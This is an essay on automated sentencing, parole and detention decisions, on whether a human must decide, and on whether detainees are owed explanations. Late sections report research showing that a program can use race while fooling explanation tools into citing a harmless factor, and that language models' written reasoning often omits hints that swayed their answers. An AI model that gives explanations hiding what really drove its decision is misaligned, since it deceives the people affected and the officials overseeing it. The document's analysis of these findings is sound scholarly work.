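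Responsibility here means that the decision is a person's own, that it reflects her values, and that she can justify it when asked. It doesn't mean that she deserves blame if it goes wrong. Suppose ProTRACTOR has a racial bias that nobody could have discovered, and Joe, who isn't prejudiced, follows it and hands down a biased sentence. We can ask him why he trusted the program, but we can't usefully ask why he chose nine years, because he had no reasons of his own for that number.

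### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Tommie Shelby thinks the community condemns an offender when it convicts him, not when it sentences him. If so, a jury could condemn the offender and ProTRACTOR could set the length of the sentence. Taylor could reply that people convicted of the same offence may have done things of very different gravity. But a judge could explain in open court how serious the robbery was, then let the program convert her assessment into a number of years. Her explanation might mean more to a victim than the number alone, and she would be responsible for the condemnation even though she didn't choose the number.

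Other critics, including David Boonin, object that the wish to condemn people can't justify imprisoning them, since a public statement would condemn them with far less harm. Taylor's argument survives this objection because he needs only some other justification for prison, such as reducing crime. If the state is going to pass sentence anyway, condemning the offender at the same time adds little harm.

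Keeping a human judge would do more harm if the program were better than the judge. Suppose that Judy gives 10 of every 100 offenders two years too many, and that a better program would do this to only 5. Keeping Judy would then mean ten extra years in prison for every 100 sentences. We can't tell from Taylor's case whether condemnation is worth those extra years, because ProTRACTOR is only as good as Judy. Defenders of automated sentencing, such as Frej Klem Thomsen, are mostly interested in programs that are better than judges.

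One could also argue that Joe remains responsible, because he can overrule ProTRACTOR at any moment and knows what each sentence is when he signs it. Similarly, a government minister who signs whatever her officials draft still has to answer for it. Taylor replies that Joe must answer for relying on the program, but not for each result. He admits that people's intuitions differ about whether to blame Joe when a reliable program occasionally goes wrong, but says his argument requires only that the sentences are not Joe's own decisions.

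### Meaningful public control

Taylor doesn't conclude that courts must avoid such programs. He borrows the idea of "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people think humans must keep such control over machines that can kill. A commander who may veto a strike but has no time to think about it lacks this control.

The obvious version for courts would give judges meaningful control over each sentence. A judge could use ProTRACTOR if she understood its reasons and decided for herself whether they were right. Taylor thinks this may not be possible in practice. A program as good as a judge may be too complex for her to understand, the company that built it may keep its workings secret, and she may trust it too readily even if she understands it.

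Requiring only that some human have control would be too lax. A programmer at a private company who designs the software to give long sentences for burglary may be condemning burglars, but only on her own behalf. Her condemnation does little for a victim who wants to know whether the community condemns the crime.

He therefore settles on meaningful public control, which means that people with the standing to act for the political community must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. They needn't be judges. A public agency could design the program, and the agency's staff would condemn offenders by deciding in advance which crimes bring longer sentences. A private company could build it under a contract strict enough that the public's representatives, rather than the company, decide what to punish and how severely. If the program learns its own rules from data, its makers may also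 need ways to find out how it reaches its results.

This solution weakens the case against Joe. The agency's staff have never heard of the people the program will sentence. If they can condemn a burglar by choosing a general policy years before the burglary, it is hard to see why Joe can't do so by knowingly adopting the same policy. Legislatures do something similar with mandatory sentences. Michigan clearly condemned Ronald Harmelin's cocaine offence through a statute that left his judge no choice. So the trouble with Joe may be only that he doesn't know why ProTRACTOR gives some people longer sentences than others. He could fix that by studying the program, and still follow it in every case.

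The principle of meaningful public control also gives prisoners limited protection. Louisiana's parole rule and the score it relies on might well satisfy the principle, because public bodies produced both, yet nobody considered whether Calvin Alexander in particular should have parole.

### Decisions that condemn nobody

Taylor counts parole hearings as sentencing decisions, but his reasoning applies to them less easily. A sentencing judge conveys how bad a crime was, whereas a parole panel mainly predicts what a prisoner will do, and a prediction needn't condemn anyone. Some panels, including Louisiana's, also weigh how brutal the crime was, and refusing parole on that ground looks like a second condemnation. Taylor's argument then gives some reason for a person to make that part of the decision. But if the original sentence condemned the prisoner as much as he deserved, it isn't clear why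 the state should condemn him again.

The argument does not show that a person must make bail decisions. No court has convicted the defendant, so the judge should not condemn him. If refusing bail did express condemnation, the state should find a way to refuse it without condemning anyone, and a machine might help with that. The same is true of immigration detention, since its official purpose is to secure attendance and removal rather than to punish.

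### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgement. Their argument doesn't depend on condemnation. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be on trial before that neighbour, so both can regard the verdict as part of a system by which citizens govern themselves. A machine can't go to prison, so it can never change places with the defendant. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also stand trial.

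They think role reversal would matter even if it didn't make any verdict more accurate, though it may make a judge take her decision more seriously. Their argument also applies more naturally to bail than Taylor's does, because the police could arrest a judge, who would then need bail herself.

But some judges could hardly end up in the defendant's position. A judge who has been a US citizen since birth will never face detention for entering the country without inspection, and a judge of sixty will never again be a juvenile defendant. If these judges may still decide such cases, it may be enough that they are subject to the law in general, and then perhaps the people who are subject to the law don't have to be the ones who decide each case. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal serves more basic ends,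 which a state with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, the legislators who adopted a program and the engineers who built it would have a strong reason to make it fair if it would also decide any case against them.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role reversal encourages mercy and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. If mercy requires fellow feeling, they may be right. But a machine could shorten sentences for the reasons that move a merciful judge, such as illness or a terrible childhood. A dying prisoner probably cares more about being released than about how the decision-maker felt.

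Frank Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, draws on role reversal to argue that due process includes judgement by a human being, a chance to explain one's case, an explanation of the judgement and an appeal. He would require all four except in the most trivial or routine cases. His legal evidence is modest. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that even pupils facing a suspension of ten days or less must hear the charges and have a chance to answer them. Pasquale knows of no final court ruling on whether a human must conduct the hearing, but he infers that a human must because the cases have all involved humans confronting humans. However, the justices who decided *Goss* had no other kind of hearing to consider, so their silence on the question is little evidence that the law requires a human.

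His moral argument is stronger. He thinks the state owes people a hearing before someone who can feel "the boredom and violence portended by a prison stay", and that people shouldn't be able to sell this right. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a program decide, without appeal, when their benefits end. A prison could similarly offer a machine's decision next week instead of a hearing next year, and a prisoner with a very low score would have good reason to accept.

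Pasquale wants courts to reject such bargains even if some calculations show that they make people better off. This is hard to reconcile with how American courts treat other rights, since most people convicted of crimes in the United States have given up a jury trial by pleading guilty, often in return for a lighter sentence. People who think plea bargains put unfair pressure on defendants will probably think the same of the prison's offer, but they would then be objecting to the pressure rather than to the use of a machine.

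The philosopher John Tasioulas is more cautious in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks debates about AI judges and the rule of law concentrate too much on outputs, such as whether decisions follow the law, and neglect how courts reach them. He wants courts to be able to explain their decisions, someone to answer for them, and a reciprocal relation between judge and judged. The last two concerns are close to Taylor's idea of responsibility and to role reversal, but the rule of law governs bail and immigration detention as well as punishment. Tasioulas doesn't rule out replacing judges with machines. He thinks a machine that follows the law more closely may still have drawbacks, which a state might reasonably accept in a parking dispute but not when someone could go to prison.

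### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq begins by asking what a right to a human decision would give people. Engineers choose a program's aim, select its data and test it, so every machine decision already involves human judgement. The right must therefore mean that a person considers the case after the program has classified someone. European data protection law grants a version of it. Huq examines four possible grounds for the right and rejects them all.

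If people made fewer mistakes than machines, accuracy would support the right to a human decision. Huq thinks machines usually make fewer mistakes when predictions are based on plenty of past data. But a bad program can do serious damage. Michigan's MiDAS system labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those labels were wrong, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*; Pasquale puts the figure at 93%. Staff who worked with the system were wrong about 44% of the time. Huq would demand a better program, but Michigan had good reason to rely on its staff until it had one.

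A right to a human decision might also rest on the affected person's interest in taking part. Huq doubts that participation alone is valuable enough to support a right. Criminal procedure may baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm would, and a rushed hearing before an official who dislikes him may humiliate him more. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and points out that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. But those customers weren't facing prison. And if some defendants would find a machine less humiliating, they could decline a human hearing. Their preference is no reason to deny one to everyone else.

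Taking part in the process matters more when it changes the result. Huq discusses a woman in Arkansas whom an automated background check wrongly flagged, and who was refused housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into her case. He thinks her case is misleading because people whom the check had classified correctly would also ask for review, and those with money and education would be more likely to ask.

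Suppose a program detains 1,000 people, of whom 100 are harmless. All 200 detainees with lawyers appeal, as do a quarter of the 800 without. One in ten people in each group is harmless. If reviewers decide four in five appeals correctly, they free 32 harmless people and 72 dangerous ones. A harmless person has an 80% chance of getting out with a lawyer and a 20% chance without one.

The reviews have raised the number of mistakes from 100 to 140, the sort of result Huq fears. But the mistakes are of different kinds, and the reviews were worth having if a false detention is more than two and a quarter times as bad as a false release. The state could also reduce the unfairness between detainees by giving them all lawyers rather than denying them all an appeal. Much depends on how good the reviewers are, and Huq cites studies in which officials who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse.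 He would rather correct the program, for example by adding a fact that it had wrongly ignored. That may help more people in the long run, but it does nothing for someone already locked up because of the present version.

A defender of the right might say that the state owes each person a reasoned decision about him as an individual. Huq replies that officials make many important decisions without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a program's designers supply reasons when they choose what it predicts and which facts it uses. But those are reasons for using the program, and a prisoner may still want to know the reasons for the unfavorable result in his own case.

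On treating people as individuals, Huq argues, much as Schauer does, that good human judgement also relies on generalisations. He accepts that statistics about a group may be a poor basis for penalising someone for a past act, because such penalties don't deter. But bail and parole decisions depend on predictions, and deterrence is the state's interest rather than the defendant's.

The remaining ground is the effect on society as a whole. Requiring a person to make each decision limits how many the state can make, and Huq accepts that this may be desirable in some cases, such as the use of armed drones. He also considers worries that officials will trust machines too readily, that programs will give the state too much power, and that law will stop developing if judges no longer decide new cases. He thinks these may be reasons for audits, for breaking up concentrations of power, or for keeping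 human judges in some areas. They don't support an individual right, because scattered people under pressure from the state are unlikely to use their rights in ways that change the balance of power.

Slowing the state down protects liberty only when officials must hold a hearing before detaining someone. Louisiana prisoners need a hearing to get out, so more low-risk prisoners would go home if the state released them automatically instead of requiring a panel's unanimous vote.

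### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Beyond statistical calibration, the program must use sound training data, meet the usual standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits that someone still has to work out what those values require. Psyche's essay defends the same idea and proposes enforcing it through auditors or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits. Designers would have to justify their choices in light of the best available technology.

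Such a right might lead an auditor to check the developers' accuracy figures for Louisiana's TIGER score, but it wouldn't get Alexander a hearing. If TIGER passed the audit, he would have no further complaint under this right, even if the score was wrong about him. If TIGER failed, he would have to wait for the state to fix it. The legislature that made the score decisive would also probably control the auditor's budget.

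Huq would keep machines out of decisions where there is too little past data, or where nobody can measure what the program is supposed to predict. Critics of risk scores raise the measurement problem too, because there is no good measure of a propensity to violence. Huq also thinks that machines are unsuited to finding causes and making moral judgements, which would exclude them from much of what courts do at trial.

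Huq presents these limits as technical, so they last only as long as machines lack the ability. In 2020 he saw no reason to expect machines to make moral decisions well in the foreseeable future. Recent results from language models have weakened the worry that machines can't do this work. If Huq thinks they shouldn't do it however capable they become, he needs a moral argument like Taylor's.

### Where Taylor and Huq disagree

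Taylor and Huq disagree less than they seem to. Taylor's argument doesn't apply to bail, which Huq considers a suitable task for machines. Both accept that people can exercise judgement in advance by designing a program. Taylor also doesn't claim that a defendant has a right to a human judge. On his account, condemnation matters mainly to victims and the public, so Huq could accept the principle of meaningful public control and still deny that defendants have a right to a human judge.

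Huq and Taylor would disagree about a private company's program that sentenced as well as the best judges and passed every audit, but worked in a way that no public official had chosen or understood. If machines had overcome the technical limits, Huq would have no objection in principle to using it. Taylor would object because nobody who speaks for the community would have judged how bad each crime was. A victim might well share his unease. But if the program also gave fairer sentences than judges do, the people serving those sentences would have a strong reason to side with Huq.

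## Whether the person detained is owed an explanation

A prisoner refused parole will probably want to know why, whether a person or a program made the decision. Several philosophers think he has a right to know, but they disagree about what officials would have to tell him. Officials could explain what caused the decision, which rule they followed, what justifies that rule, or what would have changed the result.

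### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a state refuses parole to anyone whose computed risk of reoffending is 30% or more. Its score starts at −1.7. It adds 0.5 for each time a board has revoked the prisoner's parole and 0.3 if police first arrested him before he was 18, and it subtracts 0.6 if he has completed drug treatment. Daniel Marsh, an invented prisoner, has two revocations on file, a first arrest at 16 and no treatment. His total is −0.4, which the usual logistic formula turns into a risk of about 40%:

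$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.4}} \approx 0.40$$

The state refuses him parole. In fact a board has revoked his parole only once, and a clerk entered the same revocation twice.

| Kind of explanation | What officials tell Marsh | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of this output | Two revocations added 1.0 to your total, and your early arrest added 0.3. | Notice the clerk's mistake and contest the refusal |
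| General rule | Here are the formula and the 30% cut-off. | Check the sum and plan for his next application |
| Justification of the rule | People with revocations reoffend more often, and the legislature thinks preventing their crimes is worth holding some harmless people. | Argue against the rule, or accept it |
| What would have changed the result | With completed drug treatment, your risk would have been about 27%. | Enrol in treatment |

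If officials tell Marsh only about the treatment, he may spend a year waiting for a course and taking it. But with the correct number of revocations his risk is about 29%, so he should already be free. Officials could just as truthfully have told him that one fewer revocation would have changed the result. Whoever chooses which fact to tell him also decides whether he finds out about the mistake.

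Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed a result, have become the standard approach in machine learning research, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks they have a hidden drawback. The recipient must take the advice on authority, because he doesn't learn the reasons for the decision or how reliable the procedure was. She imagines a child protection program that tells parents they can get their child back if they move house or get mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them, and the state would gain a good deal of control over how they live.

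*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between recourse, in which someone changes his circumstances to get a better decision, and contestability, in which he gets the decision reversed because it was unjustified. If a bank rejects a borrower because many of her neighbours default, she could seek recourse by moving house or contest the decision by arguing that their debts shouldn't count against her. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise tie the right to an explanation in courts that use AI to what people need to contest a decision.

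Even a good explanation may not be enough to overturn a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined disputes over algorithmic decisions in areas such as jobs, credit and housing, and found that people without access to the evidence succeeded in only 1 of 11 cases. The sample is small, and the paper doesn't claim that access would have won the other ten. But even once Marsh knows that two revocations counted against him, he still needs the board's records to prove that there was only one.

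Marsh might not accept the refusal, whichever of these explanations he gets. The justification probably has the best chance of persuading him, because he could understand the formula perfectly and still think it absurd to hold a missed curfew against him.

### Informed self-advocacy

The best-known argument for a right to explanation is Kate Vredenburgh's, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He can't show that he is innocent, and he couldn't have kept out of trouble by obeying the rules, because nobody has told him what they are. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

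1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected.
3. Opaque institutions threaten this interest.
4. Explanations of the rules protect it better than other kinds of information do.
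5. Institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to them.

She considers the interest weighty when people can't avoid an institution and its officials have power over them. Prisons plainly meet both conditions. Her argument also applies to human bureaucracies, which can be as baffling as any algorithm, so a parole board that denies parole without explanation threatens the interest as well.

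To support the fourth premise, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realised that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence wouldn't have known how to interpret it. They would have needed to know why employers thought the test was relevant, so that they could judge whether it was.

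She therefore wants officials to state the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. She also wants people to know what generally causes the outcomes the rules reward, so that they can change their conduct. She doesn't think officials usually need to give the detailed history of each decision. Her example is an Australian program, later known as Robodebt, which averaged people's yearly income across the year to find those who had been overpaid benefits. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong in their own cases.

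Knowing the method wouldn't be enough for Marsh, because the error is in his file, not the formula. Vredenburgh addresses this problem in her discussion of cost. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one may be expensive to produce and too hard for him to use. She would have institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free experts and advocates, much as welfare offices have caseworkers. An advocate who had seen fifty files like Marsh's would know to check for duplicate entries. Such help would make the right to an explanation more useful, but it might be expensive for a state that currently gives prisoners no help with parole.

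Some systems are too complicated to describe accurately in simple terms. Vredenburgh thinks the right to an explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to conform to their rules, when the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm. That seems to rule out a secret or unintelligible risk score for parole.

It doesn't so clearly exclude Louisiana's treatment of Calvin Alexander, who lost his parole hearing because of a moderate score. Even a perfect explanation of how his old parole violations raised his score would not have enabled him to change them. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process. But an explanation could have helped Alexander argue publicly that the rule was unfair.

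### Reasons owed to the public

On Vredenburgh's account, the state owes Marsh an explanation because of what he could do with it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the state owes explanations mainly to the political community that gives officials their power.

He argues that power over other people threatens their freedom and their standing as equals, even when officials use it well. For that power to be justified, officials must normally exercise it within proper limits, following known rules and answering for what they do. They must also have the right to exercise it, which in a democracy comes from the public's authorisation. Both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials meet them. Citizens can't find this out if officials rely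 on a program and nobody can explain how it makes its decisions.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose a thousand litter constables at random, tells them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. He may be a constable, but neither of you can prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over you. A prison guard who kept someone locked up because of a score no one could trace to a lawful decision would be in a similar position.

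In March 2025, for example, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk reports 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal records check. It didn't show the students the evidence or explain how it was using AI, so the public couldn't tell whether officials were applying the stated policy, let alone whether the policy was a good one.

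Lazar's argument applies even when the people affected by a decision have no complaint of their own. If a secret program detains only people who really are dangerous, the public can still object that it never had a chance to check. But the argument may do very little for Marsh. Lazar thinks officials can often satisfy the publicity requirement by explaining the system as a whole, and that where secrecy is necessary they can explain it to the public's representatives. A legislative committee could learn everything about the parole formula while Marsh remained in his cell, unaware of the extra revocation.

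Pamuk also prefers to justify whole systems, though she is more interested in political argument than in whether officials followed proper procedure. She would make governments defend what a program aims to predict, how well its makers trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. For parole, someone could ask why a score should predict return to prison instead of violent crime, a question that would not come up in an explanation of Marsh's own result.

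### The case against the right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular decision, a right to an explanation of a whole system, and a right based on the idea that power needs public justification. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it.

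Marsh's case shows how an explanation might be unnecessary. If a tribunal would check his file and correct the mistake, he doesn't need to understand the score. If the formula were a neural network with millions of weights, people might not be able to follow a true account of how it reached 40%. And if the aim is to stop the state using a biased program, an auditor who compares results for thousands of prisoners will find out more than any one prisoner could from a letter.

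Karlan and Kugelberg also think it is arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on science. A central bank may raise interest rates on the advice of an economic model that few people understand, and some people will lose their jobs as a result. Hardly anyone thinks the bank owes each of them an explanation of the model. A defender of the right to explanation could answer that a parole refusal is a decision about a named person, whom the state will hold by force. That is a good answer, but it supports a right to explanation whether a machine or a board made the decision.

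People want explanations so that they can judge whether decisions are fair, control their own lives and spot wider social harm. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) argues that these purposes often call for the reasons behind a decision, which may be difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. (Isaac Taylor, who wrote about Judge Joe, is a different philosopher.) We can learn from a program that Marsh's early arrest made a difference without learning whether anyone considered it a good reason to hold him. She suggests evaluating such systems by their outcomes instead.

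A newer objection is that explanations can make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) start from Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy. To serve that interest, an explanation must be reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers, whether people or AI systems, have to discover what matters as they go along.

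This conflict doesn't arise when a clerk calculates a release date, because the law has already fixed what counts. But when a parole board is deciding whether a man has changed, one member may notice something in how he talks about his victim that bears on his risk but is hard to put into words. If she may rely only on reasons that an outsider can check, she will probably fall back on his attendance at classes, and her prediction may get worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't ground a general right to full explanations, though they allow that decision-makers sometimes owe them on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

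### Whether prison is an exception

Detention seems to fit at least the first of those grounds, since a state should have lawful authority to hold someone and be able to show it. Mistakes in detention are also harder to discover than those in most of the other examples in this debate. A borrower wrongly rejected by one bank may get a loan elsewhere and repay it, but a man held as dangerous can't show that he would have been harmless outside. Checking the basis for the decision may be the only way to find the mistake.

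This also weakens the comparison with medicine, where many patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that doctors can test a treatment in trials and usually share their patients' interests. A prison system has less opportunity to test its predictions, and its officials have more to fear from releasing a dangerous person than from holding a harmless one.

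But the seriousness of detention is also a reason to want accurate decisions. Suppose a board that relies on anything it notices wrongly holds 15 of every 100 prisoners, while a board that relies only on checkable reasons wrongly holds 20. Explanations would justify the five extra wrongful detentions only if they helped enough people to get out. If appeals based on those reasons freed a third of the 20, about 13 would remain, slightly fewer than under the first board. If appeals freed only one or two, 18 or 19 would remain, and the second board would do worse.

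The state can give Marsh most of what he needs without losing any accuracy. It can decide his case exactly as it does now and then send him the recorded facts, the formula and the cut-off. Explaining decisions reduces accuracy only when officials have to change how they decide. So a prisoner has a very strong claim to explanations that don't require such a change, and a weaker claim to a full account of everything that influenced a board or a complicated program.

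Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to ground a right. That argument is unconvincing for detention. Courts let every defendant see the evidence, even though few defendants are innocent. Suppose a state refuses parole to 5,000 people a year, and a mistake in the file decides the result for 2% of them. An auditor who checks 250 files at random will find about five of these mistakes. The other 95 people will stay in prison unless the state checks every file, whereas a page listing the facts used and the weight given to each would give all 100 a chance to find the mistake in their own case.

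Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that this is only a right to see one's file, but seeing the file may not be enough. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation but a high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. He worked out that an evaluator had answered one question about him wrongly, but he couldn't show how much the mistake had affected his score because the company kept the tool's weights secret.

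### The reasons people give

It would be unfair to require machines to give explanations that human officials can't give either. People often don't know why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the pair's position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

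Judges may do something similar. The war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o came from an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). Sympathy rather than precedent swayed the judges, yet their written reasons discussed precedent and policy without mentioning the defendant's character. The experiment was small and can't show whether the judges were hiding their reasons or didn't know them. Either way, a defendant who read the opinion would have learned little about why he lost.

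Written reasons can be valuable even so. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a board refuses Marsh "because he has had two revocations", it commits itself to refusing the next man with two revocations, other things being equal. If it releases that man, Marsh can ask what the difference was. Schauer thought some institutions sensibly avoid giving reasons because officials may not want to bind themselves before they have seen the next case.

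A stated reason can therefore restrain a board even if it isn't the members' real reason. Lazar makes a similar point in reply to the worry about rationalisation, arguing that officials can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without knowing their own minds perfectly. But a prisoner still suffers if the real reason stays hidden. He may spend years answering the board's stated objection, only for the same members to find another one.

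### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of the difficulty with machines is avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that states should use models simple enough for people to read, instead of building opaque models and trying to explain them afterwards.

One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred facts. Rudin thought that where the data consist of meaningful facts like these, a readable model can usually be as accurate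 as an opaque one. She suggested forbidding opaque models in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least making developers report how well the readable ones perform.

A readable model can still be unjust. This one counts being young or male against people, which violates Jorgensen's conditions. But anyone can see that it does this, and a defendant can check in a few seconds whether the court has his age right.

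Explanations added afterwards can't give him the same assurance. They often come from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin pointed out that if the surrogate were a perfect copy, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original in 95% of cases will give a different result for 50 of every 1,000 prisoners, so it can't explain the results they received. For the rest, it may reach the same result from different facts. Pamuk adds that a surrogate's builders must judge which parts of the original to represent closely, and that most people will depend on experts to interpret it. Those experts may work for the company that sold the program.

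Such explanations can also mislead. A popular method called LIME makes many altered copies of a person's record, sees how the program scores each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. The altered copies often look unlike real records, and in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this difference. Their program judged real defendants by race, but when it detected an altered copy, it used a harmless fact instead. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless fact. A state is unlikely to buy a program designed to do this, but the experiment shows that a program can judge people by race even when its explanations point to something else.

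### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Rudin's solution doesn't work for a language model that reads a prisoner's whole file, because nobody can read its billions of weights as a list of rules. The model can write its own explanation instead. Many models also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The working is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

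Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a statement that a professor favours option A. If the model changes its answer to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's written working mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now well over a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

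The kind of hint seems to matter a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a model had to do complicated work to use a hint, the work almost always showed up in its chain of thought. This is less reassuring for parole than for a long calculation, because a prosecutor's note recommending refusal, or a name that suggests a prisoner's race, could sway a model without it having to work anything out.

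Later research has made the simple percentages harder to interpret. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that the results are sensitive to the classifier used to judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because a short account of a complicated process has to leave things out. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but a prisoner would still have reason to object if the account left out the prosecutor's note.

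Faithfulness may also vary with language. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with less training material. If so, an immigration service that tested a model only in English couldn't assume that the model's explanations were equally faithful in a detainee's own language. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's working and its final answer, which matter because a prisoner would probably see only the answer.

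A language model's reasons also don't commit the model or any official to deciding similar cases the same way, which is the value Schauer found in a board's reasons. If a model refuses to release Marsh because of his two revocations, it may still release the next man who has two. The state could adopt the stated reason as its policy and check later decisions against it, but then the commitment would come from the state.

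Machines do have one advantage over human boards. A board can't forget Marsh and decide his case again without the prosecutor's note, but an investigator can give a language model the same file a hundred times with the note and a hundred times without it. If the model refuses him 80 times with the note and 30 times without, the note is affecting its decisions, whatever reasons it gives. The same test would show the effect of the extra revocation. But Marsh can't run it from his cell. He would need someone with access to the model and his file, and the authority to reopen his case if the test showed a problem.

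## What the law requires

If a prisoner thinks his score is wrong, what he can demand depends on where and why the state is holding him. The law usually gives less protection to someone seeking early release than to someone awaiting trial. Many of the leading rulings on automated decisions come from disputes about credit, so lawyers have to work out how far those rulings apply to prison.

### Europe's two rules on automated decisions

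The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, explicitly accepted by the person, or authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Under the third, the law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list them. The right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in the preamble, which guides courts but creates no rights by itself. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

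Most prisoners can't use any of this, because the GDPR doesn't apply when the authorities process data to prevent or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. That exclusion covers police custody, prison and parole. Huq treats Article 22 as the most important version of a right to a human decision, and bail and sentencing are among the decisions he considers, but he mentions an exclusion for criminal and security investigations only in a footnote. The GDPR normally does apply to immigration detention when it is an administrative rather than a criminal measure, so a person awaiting deportation may have stronger data rights than a convicted prisoner.

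Police, prisons and criminal courts come under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually known as the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to forbid solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The only safeguard it specifies is the right to obtain human intervention. A member state could therefore pass a parole law like Louisiana's if it also gave prisoners that right.

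The preamble to the EU directive lists an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision among the suitable safeguards. Article 11 itself includes neither, and the directive's right of access, unlike the GDPR's, does not cover information about the logic of an automated decision.

The directive would still help Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner whose file recorded one parole revocation twice. He could ask for the data about him and have the duplicate removed without understanding the formula. States may restrict access to protect investigations or public security, and they may apply ordinary criminal procedure to data in court files. Even then, he could ask the data protection authority to check the file for him.

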